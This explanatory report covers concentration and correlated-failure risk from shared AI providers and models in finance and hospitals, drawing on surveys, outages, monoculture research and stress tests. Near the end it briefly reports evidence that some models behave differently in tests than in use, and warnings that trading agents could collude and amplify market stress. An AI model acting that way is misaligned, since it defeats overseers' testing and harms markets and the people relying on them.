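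Suppose that five companies sell AI triage software, each to a fifth of a country's hospitals. The index is 5 × 20² = 2,000, slightly above the American threshold. But four of the companies build their software on the same model, and the other uses a different one. If the regulator counts models instead of software companies, the shares are 80 and 20 per cent, and the index is 80² + 20² = 6,800. Dividing the index by 10,000 gives the chance that two hospitals picked at random have the same provider. They have a 20 per cent chance of sharing a software company and a 68 per cent chance of sharing a model.

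The index cannot properly handle the next layer down, cloud providers, because a hospital can depend on more than one of them. Suppose the popular model runs on cloud X and the other model on cloud Y, but the fifth software company keeps its patient database on X. Every hospital would stop if X failed, and a fifth of them would also stop if Y failed, so the two clouds' shares add up to 120 per cent. A simpler measure is the share of hospitals that would stop if a given provider failed. That share is 20 per cent for any of the software companies, 80 per cent for the popular model and 100 per cent for cloud X.

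A hospital with two providers is also hard to count, because a list of suppliers doesn't show whether it needs both or can manage with either. If each provider is down one day in a hundred, independently of the other, a hospital that needs both loses triage on about two days in a hundred, while one that can use either loses it on one day in 10,000.

Market share usually means share of revenue, which can misidentify the provider that people rely on most. If hospitals spend 90 per cent of their AI budgets on a provider that drafts letters and 10 per cent on one that runs triage, the smaller provider is the one whose failure would harm patients. A regulator would do better to weight each provider by how much critical work depends on it, measured, for example, by the number of emergency patients whose care relies on it.

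### Concentration at each layer

The most detailed official guide to measuring this concentration is *Monitoring Adoption of Artificial Intelligence and Related Vulnerabilities in the Financial Sector* (2025), from the Financial Stability Board, which coordinates the work of national financial authorities. The report includes a case study of generative AI (AI that produces text, images or code), which divides the supply chain into five layers: chips, cloud computing, training data, models and applications.

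Chips are the most concentrated layer. Cloud computing is also highly concentrated, because new entrants would have to match years of investment and customers find it expensive to leave. In training data, a company with many users collects more data, which improves its service and attracts more users. Models are expensive to develop, which favours a few large companies, although open-weight models, whose internal parameters anyone can download, have made entry easier. In applications, a few companies dominate some products, while many compete in others.

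A bank that rents computing from Google and also uses Google's models depends on one company for both services. The Financial Stability Board therefore suggests counting "closely connected" providers together.

The market share of an open-weight model overstates how much hospitals depend on its developer, because a hospital that runs a downloaded copy on its own computers can carry on if the developer goes bankrupt. A flaw in the model would still be present in every copy.

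### Criticality and substitutability

Concentration does little harm if the service is unimportant or easy to replace. The Financial Stability Board therefore assesses concentration together with criticality and substitutability. An AI service is critical to a financial institution if its failure could significantly impair the institution's viability, its critical operations or its ability to meet key legal obligations. The table lists some of the Board's proposed indicators, with rough equivalents for hospitals.

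| Quantity | Proposed indicator for finance | Rough equivalent for hospital triage |
|---|---|---|
| Outside supply | Share of AI applications that third parties implement | Share of triage systems that hospitals buy instead of building |
| Indirect exposure | Share of bought software that relies on AI | Share of ordinary hospital software with a model inside it |
| Criticality | Registers of critical AI services and their providers | List of departments that could not treat patients without AI |
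| Concentration | Number of critical AI services that depend on one provider or a connected group | Number of hospitals whose triage runs on one model |
| Substitutability | Cost and time of switching, and number of competitive providers | Days needed to move triage to another model |
| Systemic importance | Share of the sector's assets in institutions whose critical operations use third-party AI | Share of emergency patients whose hospitals depend on bought AI |

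Authorities have made the most progress on the top row, which needs only a questionnaire. The Financial Stability Board surveyed its members in early 2025 and received 28 replies, one from an international organisation and the rest from authorities in 19 jurisdictions. Many authorities asked firms whether they used third-party AI. Only a few asked how critical it was, and they mostly accepted the firms' own ratings. There was little evidence that anyone had studied substitutability in depth.

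A firm's honest rating of a service may still be too low for the regulator's purposes. A bank rates a service by how much losing it would hurt the bank. It has no way of knowing that forty other banks would lose the same service at the same time, including the rival to which it plans to send its customers.

### What surveys of financial firms show

Finance has better figures than any other sector, and the broadest are in the Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance's *The 2026 Global AI in Financial Services Report* (2026). Between October 2025 and January 2026, the centre surveyed 628 organisations: 352 financial firms, 146 companies that sell AI to them and 130 regulators. Of the 615 that answered a question about models, 423 (69 per cent) used OpenAI's. Among financial firms alone, the share was 76 per cent, with fintechs (younger, technology-based firms) at 85 per cent and traditional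 institutions such as banks and insurers at 64 per cent.

Organisations chose whether to take part in the survey, and those most interested in AI were probably the most likely to. More than a third of the financial firms had fewer than roughly 50 employees, so the percentages are a poor measure of how much of the world's banking uses OpenAI. The Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance also warns that the market will have changed since the survey.

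Firms could name several providers. The 342 financial firms that answered named the ten listed providers 896 times, an average of about 2.6 per firm. If every one of those relationships counts equally, OpenAI has 29 per cent of them and the HHI is about 1,700, just below the US threshold for a highly concentrated market. A headline could therefore accurately say that three-quarters of firms use OpenAI or that no provider has a third of the market. Neither figure shows how many firms would have to stop work if OpenAI's service failed. *Global Watchdogs Struggle to Track Risks From Advanced AI in Finance* (2026), a PYMNTS news report on the survey, describes the respondents as "relying on OpenAI", although they had reported only that they used it.

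Other evidence suggests that large banks have become less dependent on OpenAI. Evident, a company that tracks AI in banking, found that the share of AI uses disclosed by the world's largest banks that relied on OpenAI's technology fell from roughly half to about a third by the end of 2025. Banking Exchange's *Banks Reduce Reliance on OpenAI Models, Analysis Reveals* attributes the change to competition from Anthropic and Google. Banks choose what to disclose, so the figures may leave out important internal systems. The change may also have reduced concentration in models while increasing it elsewhere, since Google won some of this business from banks that were already its cloud customers.

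Britain has the best data over time. The Bank of England's *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2026) is the fourth edition of a survey it runs with the Financial Conduct Authority. According to DIGIT's *How Autonomous Are AI Agents in UK Finance?* (2026), 196 firms took part and 105 completed the full questionnaire. Outside suppliers implemented 39 per cent of the AI systems that firms reported, up from 33 per cent in 2024, and 53 per cent of those that firms rated highly material, up from 35 per cent.

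The second increase matters more. In 2024, a system from an outside supplier was about 1.1 times as likely as an in-house one to be highly material, and by 2026 it was about 1.8 times as likely. If the answers are representative, firms are now more likely to use outside suppliers for their most important AI than for the rest. The two regulators caution that the respondents and the scope of the survey changed between editions, so some of the shift may come from who answered.

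The three largest cloud and computing providers had 79 per cent of the relationships that firms reported in 2026. However that share is divided among them, the HHI is at least 2,080, so this layer is highly concentrated. The Bank of England's *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2024) gave a similar figure of 73 per cent for cloud providers, so concentration there was high and fairly stable. It gave 44 per cent for the top three providers of models and 33 per cent for those of data. The Financial Stability Board notes that the share for models was only 18 per cent in 2022, so it more than doubled in two years.

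A newer source is incident reporting under the Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA), the EU's law on the resilience of financial firms' information technology. Since January 2025, the law has required firms to report major incidents to their supervisors. *Third parties cause third of ICT failures, Dora report shows* (Walker, 2026) covers the first annual report on these incidents. According to that coverage, outside suppliers caused a third of the failures in information and communications technology (ICT), and EU regulators described the risk as highly interconnected and international.

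This record of failures is more useful than a survey of opinions, but it covers all kinds of technology, so it is only indirect evidence about AI. It also doesn't show whether outside suppliers are less dependable than firms' own staff, because that depends on how much of the technology each runs. For example, suppliers that cause a third of the failures are doing better than the firms if they run half of the technology, but much worse if they run a tenth.

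### What supervisors cannot yet see

Most financial supervisors have no comparable figures of their own. PYMNTS reports that 24 per cent of the regulators in the Cambridge survey collected data on AI adoption, and that 43 per cent had no plans to start within two years. According to the Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance, 18 per cent collected data on firms' dependence on third-party AI.

The Financial Stability Board's findings are more encouraging, with a large majority of authorities collecting data on adoption. The difference is probably due to the samples. The Board's members come mostly from large economies with well-staffed regulators, while about three-fifths of the regulators in the Cambridge sample were from emerging and developing economies. Even among the Board's members, fewer than half collected data every year, and none did so more often. A supervisor who collects data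 that rarely could miss much of a change like the one Evident found among the large banks.

The largest gap concerns indirect dependence on suppliers' own suppliers, which financial regulators call "nth parties". Few banks buy AI chips, for example, but many depend on chipmakers through their cloud providers. The Financial Stability Board considers this one of the hardest areas to assess, because the supply chains are complex and financial institutions have little ability to monitor AI companies.

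A company can depend on AI without having a contract for it. A bank's programmers can download an open-weight model or a free software library without signing anything, and if it contains a serious bug, the bank has nobody to hold responsible. A supplier can also add AI to a product the bank already has. For example, an update might add a model for reading invoices to accounting software the bank bought years ago, while the bank's list of AI suppliers stays the same.

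The Financial Stability Board found that when firms adapt a provider's model, some report the result as a third-party model and others as their own. The British figure of 39 per cent for outside suppliers may therefore be too low as a measure of dependence, since some "in-house" systems could be modified versions of a model from OpenAI or Google.

Firms often can't see into the systems they buy either. DIGIT reports that 34 per cent of respondents in the British survey cited limited transparency into external AI systems as a constraint on using them. In 2026 the Bank of England told a parliamentary committee that it and the FCA had set up a consortium of public bodies and companies, which was working on concentration risks, including those from model providers.

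A supervisor could trace indirect dependence by asking each supplier of a critical function which suppliers it could not operate without, then asking those suppliers the same question. In the triage example, five software companies would name two models, the model developers would name two clouds, and three rounds of questions would show that every hospital depends on cloud X. EU financial firms already keep registers of their technology contracts, and supervisors use these registers when choosing which providers to oversee.

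The answers would go out of date quickly. A software company that uses a model through an API can switch to another in days, and some products choose a model for each request. The supervisor would also need powers over companies several steps removed from any bank or hospital, many of them abroad. It would probably be enough to trace the supply chain for critical functions and stop where a replacement is easy to find.

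### Failures that revealed hidden dependence

Some dependence becomes visible only when a provider fails. On 19 July 2024, CrowdStrike sent out a faulty update to its security software, which crashed Windows computers. Microsoft estimated that the update affected 8.5 million machines. These were less than 1 per cent of all Windows machines, but airlines, banks, broadcasters and hospitals relied on them.

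CrowdStrike withdrew the update after 78 minutes, but technicians still had to repair many of the computers by hand. Delta Air Lines cancelled about 7,000 flights over five days, while its American rivals recovered much sooner. The airlines faced the same fault in the same product, so the length of the disruption depended a good deal on the user.

*Patient Care Technology Disruptions Associated With the CrowdStrike Outage* (Tully et al., 2025) used scans of internet-reachable systems at 2,232 American hospitals and found disruption at 759 of them, about a third. Roughly a fifth of the services that failed were directly involved in patient care, such as access to health records. The scans could detect that a service had stopped responding but not why, so some of the failures may have had other causes. A regulator would still want this kind of figure before an outage, to show how many hospitals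 a single supplier can disrupt at once and in which services.

The Amazon Web Services (AWS) outage of 20 October 2025 better illustrates indirect dependence. By Amazon's account, a fault in an automated system left a widely used database in its Virginia region without a valid internet address. Engineers restored the database in under three hours, but other Amazon services that relied on it took most of the day to recover. The outage disrupted the messaging service Signal, several British banks and the website of Britain's tax authority, and took down Perplexity, an AI search engine. British customers who couldn't open their banking apps that morning had no contract with AWS and no reason to think the apps depended on a data centre in Virginia.

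AI services also have outages of their own. ChatGPT and OpenAI's API were unreliable for much of 10 June 2025, after a routine operating system update cut many of OpenAI's servers off from the network. On 18 November 2025, an oversized configuration file crashed software at Cloudflare, a company that relays and protects traffic for many websites, and for several hours many people could reach neither ChatGPT nor Claude. Someone who kept one as a backup for the other could have lost access to both. A survey of model providers would have counted them as separate, since OpenAI and Anthropic are competitors with their own models.

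None of these AI failures caused a disaster on the scale of the CrowdStrike outage, possibly because critical functions did not yet depend much on AI or because the outages were short. Either explanation gives little basis for conclusions about 2027, given how quickly firms have been moving important systems to outside suppliers.

### Use without dependence

A service can be widely used and still easy to do without. Most people who use a chatbot to draft emails could write the emails themselves. The British survey shows how much use and dependence can differ. DIGIT reports that 80 per cent of the firms that completed the full questionnaire had deployed AI agents, which are systems that carry out tasks in several steps. But only 2 per cent had deployed agents with broad autonomy, and no more than 9 per cent expected to use agents within a year for sensitive activities such as executing trades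 or initiating payments.

A firm may depend on an AI agent even if the agent has little autonomy. An analyst who approves every recommendation from an AI system may be unable to produce the recommendations, or enough of them, when the system is down. The direct way to test for this dependence is to observe what people do when they lose access, as a few economists have done.

*Does Generative AI Facilitate Investor Trading?* (Cheng, Lin and Zhao, 2024) compares share trading during ChatGPT outages with trading at other times. The Financial Stability Board cites it as an early example of a method that supervisors could use. Trading volume fell during the outages, and it fell more for companies that had just released news, which suggests that some investors were using ChatGPT to interpret the news. Price swings and the gap between buying and selling prices also became smaller. The study is good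 evidence that investors used ChatGPT, but it doesn't show that the market needed it, because trading continued during the outages and, measured by that gap, became cheaper.

A longer interruption began in Italy at the end of March 2023, when the country's data protection authority ordered OpenAI to stop processing Italians' data and OpenAI blocked access to ChatGPT there for about four weeks. The economists Kreitmeir and Raschky used the ban to study programmers on GitHub, a website where people store and share code. They first compared more than 8,000 users in Italy and other European countries, and found that the Italians' output fell by about half in the first two working days after the ban and then recovered. The Italians also turned to tools that get around internet blocks.

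The result changed when Kreitmeir and Raschky extended the work to more than 36,000 users. *The Heterogeneous Productivity Effects of Generative AI* (2024) reports that less experienced programmers in Italy produced more and better code for a short time after the ban, perhaps because they had been spending time on poor suggestions from ChatGPT. Experienced programmers became less productive at routine tasks. It would be a mistake to quote the first result alone as proof of heavy dependence.

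Dependence is hard to measure accurately with either study's method. Short outages can understate it, because people postpone work until the service returns, or overstate it, because people haven't had time to find an alternative. If users can evade a ban, its measured effect includes the inconvenience of evading it as well as the loss of the service. In 2023, ChatGPT was a few months old, so hardly anyone had reorganised their work around it. Repeating the Italian study today might show a much larger effect, particularly in companies that have stopped hiring junior programmers.

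Supervisors can test how much a critical function depends on AI without waiting for an accident. For example, they could ask a hospital to switch off its AI triage on a quiet afternoon and record how many patients the staff can sort per hour. The result would be specific to that hospital and that afternoon, but it would measure dependence directly, which market shares cannot do.

### Are large cloud providers a danger or a protection?

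The argument over concentration is oldest in cloud computing, where the case for large providers is strong. A company as large as Amazon or Microsoft can employ thousands of security specialists, replace failed machines within minutes and keep copies of data in several cities, while a district hospital may have a few technicians and a server room in the basement. The Financial Stability Board agrees that well-resourced third parties can improve an institution's cyber and operational resilience. It also warns that using too many providers can make systems complicated and hard to manage. A rule that forced hospitals to use several providers could therefore make them less reliable.

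The argument against concentration is that a large provider's failure affects far more people. Whether this outweighs the better reliability of large providers depends on how much worse it is for hospitals to fail together than separately.

In the earlier triage example, with its invented figures, a day without triage cost a hospital and its patients €120,000 if neighbouring hospitals could take the patients, and €500,000 if every hospital was down. Suppose 100 hospitals run triage on their own servers, and each server is down three days a year, at different times from the others. That makes 300 hospital-days at €120,000, or €36 million a year. If all 100 move to one cloud that is down for half a day a year, they lose 50 hospital-days at €500,000, or €25 million. The cloud is the better choice, even though only its failure makes the national news.

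The two options do the same harm when the cloud is down for 0.72 days a year. In this example, the cloud has to be a little over four times as reliable as the hospitals' own servers to make up for its failures hitting every hospital at once. A large provider might well be that much more reliable than a basement server room, but it would have more difficulty outperforming a well-run regional data centre by that margin. The comparison would also change if a very long outage did more harm per day than a short one.

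The calculation also assumes that hospitals with their own servers fail independently, and the CrowdStrike outage gives reason to doubt this. Many of the computers that crashed were in their owners' offices, airports and wards rather than in the cloud, and they failed together because they ran the same security software. Hospitals that leave a large cloud provider can still fail together if they keep the same operating system, security software and AI model.

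A provider's market share can also exaggerate how much would fail at once. The large clouds divide their data centres into regions to keep a fault in one from spreading to the rest. If this separation worked perfectly, a regulator could treat each region as a separate provider, and the index for cloud computing would be much lower. The AWS outage began in one region, Virginia, and customers whose systems ran entirely elsewhere were often unaffected. But some of Amazon's worldwide services depended on that region, and so did many customers who had never thought about where their suppliers' software ran.

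The unit of measurement should therefore be whatever can fail as a whole. A fire can disable a building, the October 2025 fault affected a cloud region and the services tied to it, and a flaw in a model affects every copy, whichever cloud it runs in. A regulator could calculate the share of critical functions at risk from each kind of failure separately. Hospitals whose systems are spread across several data centers may be well protected against a fire but still have no protection against a bad update to a model they all use.

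## Correlated failure: when many organisations use similar models

A country could try to protect its hospitals from a shared failure by having them use AI models from several unrelated companies. How much this helps depends on how often the models fail together. They may stop at the same time because they run in the same data centre. They may also make the same mistakes because they were trained on much the same text, so a hospital that uses one company's model to check another's may get the same wrong answer from both.

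### Why adding more providers may not help

Correlation measures how strongly two events go together. For the failures of two firms, it is 0 if they are independent and 1 if the firms always fail together. Suppose *n* firms each fail on a given day with probability *p*, and every pair has correlation *r*. Each firm counts as 1 if it fails and 0 if it doesn't. The variance of each number, which measures how much it varies around its average, is *p*(1 − *p*). The covariance of any two, which measures how much they vary together, is *rp*(1 − *p*).

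The share of firms that fail is the sum of these numbers divided by *n*. To get its variance, add up the *n* variances and the *n*(*n* − 1) covariances and divide by *n*²:

Var(share) = [*n* · *p*(1 − *p*) + *n*(*n* − 1) · *r* · *p*(1 − *p*)] / *n*² = *p*(1 − *p*)[*r* + (1 − *r*)/*n*]

Adding firms shrinks the term (1 − *r*)/*n* but does not change *r*. The variance therefore never falls below *r* · *p*(1 − *p*), however many firms there are.

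The table gives results for firms that each fail one day in 100. The standard deviation, the square root of the variance, shows roughly how far a typical day is from the average. The last column assumes that harm grows with the square of the share of firms that fail, so twice as many failures do four times as much harm.

| Correlation | Average share that fails | Standard deviation, 100 firms | Standard deviation, 1,000 firms | Average harm, 100 firms (independent = 1) |
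|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1% | 1.0 percentage point | 0.3 points | 1 |
| 0.3 | 1% | 5.5 points | 5.5 points | 16 |
| 1 | 1% | 10 points | 10 points | 50 |

The average loss of service is the same in every row. Having ten times as many firms makes independent failures much easier to absorb, but at a correlation of 0.3 it makes almost no difference.

Two groups of hospitals can have the same average correlation between their failures but differ greatly in how often every hospital fails at once. Suppose that 50 hospitals use one model and 50 use another, and that each model is down one day in 100, independently of the other. The average correlation between hospitals is about 0.5, and all 100 fail together one day in 10,000. Now suppose that each hospital has its own model, but all 100 share a network component that fails one day in 200, and separate failures at each hospital bring its total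 to one day in 100. The correlation is again about 0.5, but all 100 hospitals fail together 50 times as often. A regulator therefore needs to know what the hospitals share as well as how strongly their failures are correlated.

### Algorithmic monoculture

*Monoculture Robust Learning* (Cohen, Kleinberg and Reingold, 2026) describes algorithmic monoculture as the tendency of models that share components, such as training data, to fail on the same inputs. *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare* (Kleinberg and Raghavan, 2021), which sets out the best-known theory of monoculture, shows that it can do harm even when the models work as intended.

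In their model, two firms each hire one person from the same pool. Each firm ranks the candidates using either its own human assessor or a more accurate algorithm that its rival can also use. The firms hire in random order, and the second takes the highest-ranked remaining candidate on its list.

This simplified version uses invented figures and has two firms competing for one outstanding candidate. A human assessor spots this person 60 per cent of the time, and different assessors make independent mistakes. The algorithm does so 80 per cent of the time, but if it misses the candidate for one firm, it misses them for the other too. If both firms use people, one of them hires the candidate 84 per cent of the time, so each firm has a 42 per cent chance. A firm that switches to the algorithm alone raises its chance to 56 per cent and cuts its rival's to 36 per cent. The rival then does better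 by switching too, which leaves each firm with a 40 per cent chance. This is lower than the 42 per cent they started with, even though each firm improved its own chance by switching.

The result depends on the algorithm's accuracy. If it spotted the candidate more than 84 per cent of the time, both firms would gain from sharing it. Monoculture therefore has to be weighed against accuracy. Similarly, in triage, a patient whom one hospital wrongly sends home would get little protection from trying another hospital that uses the same model.

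Cohen and colleagues examine whether several models trained on the same data can avoid failing together. Some mistakes come from chance in the training process, such as the random numbers a model starts from, and retraining on the same data can produce a model that avoids them. Other mistakes come from gaps in the data. If a disease affects one patient in 1,000 and ten companies train on the same 1,000 records, there is a 37 per cent chance that none of the records includes the disease, and all ten models may then miss it. Adding more companies that use the same records doesn't reduce that chance. Reducing it to 1 per cent takes about 4,600 records.

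### Fleets of agents that share a model

*Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability* (Nagaraj and Lee, 2026) applies similar reasoning to a "fleet" of AI agents built on one model. It measures the fleet's risk by expected shortfall, the average loss on the worst days. Nagaraj and Lee work in the US Federal Reserve System, but the views are their own.

If 100 firms each fail one day in 100, independently of one another, an average of between four and five fail on the worst 1 per cent of days. If the firms always fail together, all 100 fail on those days. When failures are independent, the average share of firms that fail on the worst days, known as the expected shortfall, falls as the number of firms grows. Nagaraj and Lee prove that a shared model puts a floor under that share, however many firms there are.

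Agents can also pass problems on to one another. Dividing the network into separate segments can limit this contagion, but it doesn't reduce the risk from a flaw in the shared model, because that flaw is already present in every segment. If agents copy one another more when markets are under stress, their failures become correlated even without a shared fault. A shared model may also attract attackers, since one successful method could work against every agent.

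Nagaraj and Lee conclude that regulators should limit shared dependence on any single model before problems occur, because monitoring can't remove the floor. For irreversible harm, this conclusion partly assumes that no review can stop the harmful action in time. That assumption is reasonable for an agent that trades in milliseconds, but much less so for one whose large payments a bank holds for an hour. The figures in the monograph are illustrative, and Nagaraj and Lee leave fitting them to real data as an open problem. The theory is most convincing for agents that use the same model. For agents that use different models, its strength depends largely on how similar the models' mistakes are, which researchers have tried to measure.

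### Experiments on shared mistakes

*Picking on the Same Person* (2022), an early attempt by Bommasani and colleagues to measure correlated failure, compared how often every system failed the same person with how often this would happen if the systems failed independently. For example, if three systems each reject 10 per cent of suitable applicants, independence implies that all three will reject one suitable applicant in 1,000. If all three actually reject ten in 1,000, the ratio of observed to expected failures is 10. Systems trained on the same data reliably failed the same people more often than independence would predict. The results for systems built on a shared general-purpose model were mixed and depended on how developers had adapted it.

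Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, worked on a much larger scale, using multiple-choice answers from two public leaderboards. Hugging Face, a website for sharing AI models, ran one with 349 models and 12,032 questions. The other, Stanford's Helm, had 71 models and 14,042 questions. Two good models often agree because both are right, so Kim and colleagues looked only at questions that both models in a pair got wrong, and checked whether they chose the same wrong answer. On Helm, the pairs did so 60 per cent of the time on average, compared with 33 per cent for random choices among the wrong answers. On the Hugging Face leaderboard, the figures were 42 and 13 per cent.

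Models shared more mistakes when they came from the same company or had the same underlying architecture. But more accurate models also tended to make the same mistakes, even when their makers and architectures differed. If this pattern continues, hospitals could become more likely to fail together as they switch to more accurate models, even if no provider's market share changes.

One pair of models on Helm, from Google and a company called Writer, chose the same answer on 99.9 per cent of the questions that both got wrong. Kim and colleagues knew of no publicly stated link between them. A regulator who counted companies would have treated the two models as independent.

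Shared mistakes also make it harder to use one model to check another. When Kim and colleagues had one model grade the rest, it overrated less accurate models because it marked wrong answers as correct when it had made the same mistakes. The effect was especially strong for models from the same company. A hospital that wants a second model to catch the first one's errors would therefore do well to test both on the same set of cases with known answers.

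In another experiment, Kim and colleagues simulated a job market in which up to 20 firms each interviewed the top quarter of applicants. If 20 firms ranked people at random, fewer than one applicant in 300 would get no interview. When each firm used a randomly chosen language model, about one in five got none. This comparison may overstate the harm. All the firms had the same job to fill, so perfect assessors would have agreed on the best quarter and left the other three-quarters without an interview. Peng and Garg, whom Kim and colleagues cite, argue that monoculture can benefit applicants on average, since those who get offers have more firms to choose from.

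*The Oracle's Fingerprint* (Spiro, 2026) studied forecasts instead of exam questions. OpenAI's GPT-4o, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet and Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro estimated the probability of "yes" for 568 already answered questions from the forecasting website Metaculus. Spiro defined the error as the forecast minus the outcome, counting "yes" as 1 and "no" as 0. The average correlation between two models' errors was 0.77. It barely changed when Spiro left out questions whose answers the models had probably seen in training.

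The variance formula implies that averaging three forecasts with this correlation reduces random error only about as much as averaging 1.2 independent ones. But some of the correlation comes from Spiro's measure itself, because each forecaster's error includes the same outcome. Two people who answered "50 per cent" to every question would have perfectly correlated errors, even if they had answered independently. Spiro says that correlations between human forecasters are typically 0.1 to 0.3. That gap is suggestive, but the comparison is fair only if the research on people used the same measure and similar questions.

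Spiro also tested whether human forecasters had picked up the models' errors, using 179 questions open both before and after ChatGPT's launch in November 2022. People's forecasts moved towards the models', but Spiro could explain this by both moving towards the truth. The test had only about a 23 per cent chance of detecting an effect as small as the one it estimated, so it can't rule out some influence. Metaculus forecasters are also unusually skilled, and busy staff in a bank or hospital might defer to a model more readily.

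All these experiments measure answers to fixed questions, so they don't show whether models go offline at the same time. A shared mistake becomes a simultaneous failure only if many organisations face the same kind of difficult case at once, as hospitals might in the first weeks of a new epidemic.

### The choice of baseline

Any claim that models agree too much depends on an assumption about how much independent models would agree. Jo, Garg and Raghavan (2026) show in *The Subjectivity of Monoculture* that changing this assumption can completely change the result. Their doubts deserve attention because Raghavan helped develop the 2021 theory and Garg worked on the 2025 experiments with Kim.

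Suppose two triage models each judge 80 per cent of patients correctly. If their mistakes were independent and all patients equally difficult, both models would misjudge the same 4 per cent of patients. But suppose half the patients are easy cases, which each model gets right 95 per cent of the time, and half are hard cases, which each gets right 65 per cent of the time. Both models will then misjudge the same 6 per cent or so, even if they share no data or components. A researcher who ignored difficulty would wrongly attribute the extra 2 percentage points to monoculture.

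Jo and colleagues correct for this with item response theory, a method from educational testing. It estimates the probability of a correct answer as

Φ(*aθ* + *d*),

where *θ* is the model's ability, *d* reflects how easy the question is, *a* is how much ability matters for that question, and Φ is a function that turns the result into a probability between 0 and 1. They then check whether models still succeed and fail together more often than these estimates predict.

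They used data from the same two leaderboards as Kim and colleagues, with slightly different sets of models. Adjusting for question difficulty greatly reduced the measured correlation, and some strongly positive correlations became slightly negative. On this evidence alone, much of the apparent monoculture could be due to some questions being harder than others.

But the correction can also hide monoculture. The method has to estimate difficulty from the models' answers, so a question counts as hard if most of the models get it wrong. If all the models share a blind spot, the method treats the questions they miss as hard and finds nothing unusual. When Jo and colleagues analysed only OpenAI's models, those models seemed almost unrelated. The correlation reappeared as the team added other companies' models. The same thing happened with 40 closely related models the team had trained to predict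 whether people earned more than $50,000 a year.

Jo and colleagues also prove that a sufficiently flexible baseline can explain any pattern of agreement without monoculture. Data alone therefore can't establish whether monoculture exists, and researchers have to decide which causes of agreement to treat as normal. On the Hugging Face leaderboard, the models formed two clusters that seemed to correspond more closely to who made the models than to which subjects they were good at. Jo and colleagues conclude that some monoculture exists there. They can't tell whether the models on Helm are nearly independent or too similar for the method to work.

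The right baseline for a regulator depends on the decision. To estimate how much harm could occur in a day, the regulator needs the uncorrected figure, because patients misdiagnosed by every hospital suffer the same harm whether the cause is shared data or hard cases. The corrected figure is more useful for choosing a remedy. If models fail together because some patients are hard to diagnose, making hospitals buy from different companies would achieve little, and the money might be better spent on specialists.

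Jo and colleagues recommend testing a diverse set of models, choosing baselines for theoretical reasons and checking whether the conclusions hold under several baselines. A health regulator could make a more practical comparison by giving the same past cases to every triage model in use and to experienced nurses. The number of patients whom all the models miss but the nurses catch would measure how much safety hospitals lose by relying on the models alone.

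### Stress tests for a whole sector

The record of past failures is a poor guide to the risk of rare ones. If a whole sector fails once every ten years on average, a five-year record has about a 60 per cent chance of including no such failure. Financial regulators therefore also use stress tests, in which they describe a severe event and work out how institutions would cope with it.

In its January 2026 report *Artificial intelligence in financial services*, the UK Parliament's Treasury Committee called for the Bank of England and the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) to run AI-specific stress tests to prepare firms for market shocks caused by AI. The committee also wanted the government to put major AI and cloud providers under direct oversight.

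In its reply of 1 April, the Bank of England agreed that stress tests and scenario analysis were valuable, but rejected the committee's charge that it was taking a "wait and see" approach. It said it was analysing a range of economic scenarios for AI, adding AI to its cyber and operational tests, and working with other central banks on simulations of AI trading. It did not promise a separate AI stress test. According to Insurance Journal's *Bank of England Says it Is Testing AI Risks to Financial System* (2026), the committee's chair, Meg Hillier, said the Bank was "grasping the nettle to some extent".

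The Bank already has a suitable format, the system-wide exploratory scenario. It takes many kinds of financial firm through several rounds, in which they respond to one another's actions, rather than testing each bank alone. Claims Journal's *Bank of England Considers Stress Testing AI's Effect on the Financial Sector* (2026), a Bloomberg story from October, reports that AI is one option for the next exercise but that the Bank has made no decision. The current exercise, on private markets, includes a fall in the value of AI companies and a setback to AI development, so it tests whether firms could survive losing money on AI but not whether they could operate without it.

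An exercise of this kind could reveal problems that no firm can see alone. Suppose that in the scenario a popular model went offline for three days. Forty banks might each have a sensible plan to switch to the same rival model, then learn in the second round that it couldn't serve them all. The exercise might also show that banks with different AI providers relied on the same company to restore their systems.

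A stress test can't show how likely the event is, and it covers only failures that its designers have imagined. Its results would also go out of date when firms changed their models. The firms' answers may be unreliable too, because managers may not know what their AI agents would do in a crisis, even though they can say what their staff would do.

Sarah Breeden, the Bank's most senior official for financial stability, has suggested that authorities should regard simultaneous disruption at many firms as more likely than before. In her June speech *Agents of change*, Breeden (2026) pointed out that even a defence against cyber-attacks could cause such disruption. AI is finding many software flaws that firms have to fix quickly, but a faulty fix could itself take systems down, as CrowdStrike's update did in 2024. A stress test could include a case in which many firms follow good security advice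 on the same day and a faulty fix takes their systems down.

### Herding in simulated markets

Researchers can learn more about what AI agents would do by letting them trade in an artificial market. A major concern is herding, in which investors follow one another or respond to events in the same way, so that a small fall in prices becomes a large one.

Hansen and Lee (2025), in *Financial Stability Implications of Generative AI*, used language models to repeat classic experiments on herding. The models relied mostly on their own private information and followed market trends less than people do, so wider use of AI advice could mean fewer bubbles. But Hansen and Lee could make the models herd by explicitly telling them to maximise profit. This makes the result less reassuring, since many trading firms would presumably give their agents a similar instruction. Agents can also sell at the same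 moment without following one another if the same model interprets the news for all of them.

In June 2026, the Bank for International Settlements (BIS), an organisation of central banks, launched a larger study with the Bank of England and Germany's Bundesbank. According to the BIS's *Project Logos* (2026) page, the project will compare portfolio managers that follow fixed rules with others that use language models. It will examine how the models interpret information and invest over time, and what makes their decisions more or less correlated. It will also study behaviour under stress and possible ways to influence it, according to a project poster, BIS's *Project Logos*.

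The project could identify designs that make herding worse. For example, researchers could simulate the same market twice, once with every manager using the same model and once with a mixture of models, and compare how far prices fall after bad news. Predicting how real markets would behave would be harder, because firms give their agents confidential instructions, data and trading limits that the simulation may not reproduce. Breeden also mentions evidence that some models behave differently in tests than in use.

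The danger is probably still limited. Business Quarter's *Bank warns over autonomous financial AI* (2026) reports that the Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee, which monitors risks to the whole financial system, considers the use of agents in systemically important functions limited so far. But in the 2026 survey by the Bank and the FCA, 46 per cent of firms that completed the full questionnaire had agents that could act within set restrictions, and 22 per cent had agents with conditional autonomy. The Bank's *Financial Stability Report* (2026), published in November, warns that AI is deepening connections across the financial system through common technologies and providers. Jakubowski's *Bank of England warns AI trading agents could amplify market stress* (2026) reports that Jonathan Hall, a member of the committee, has said trading agents could collude, amplify price swings and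 threaten the supply of willing buyers and sellers.

### Halting the whole market

Breeden has asked, without proposing a rule, whether financial markets need new guardrails, similar to circuit breakers or kill switches, that would limit or stop trading across the whole market if faulty AI models caused a crash.

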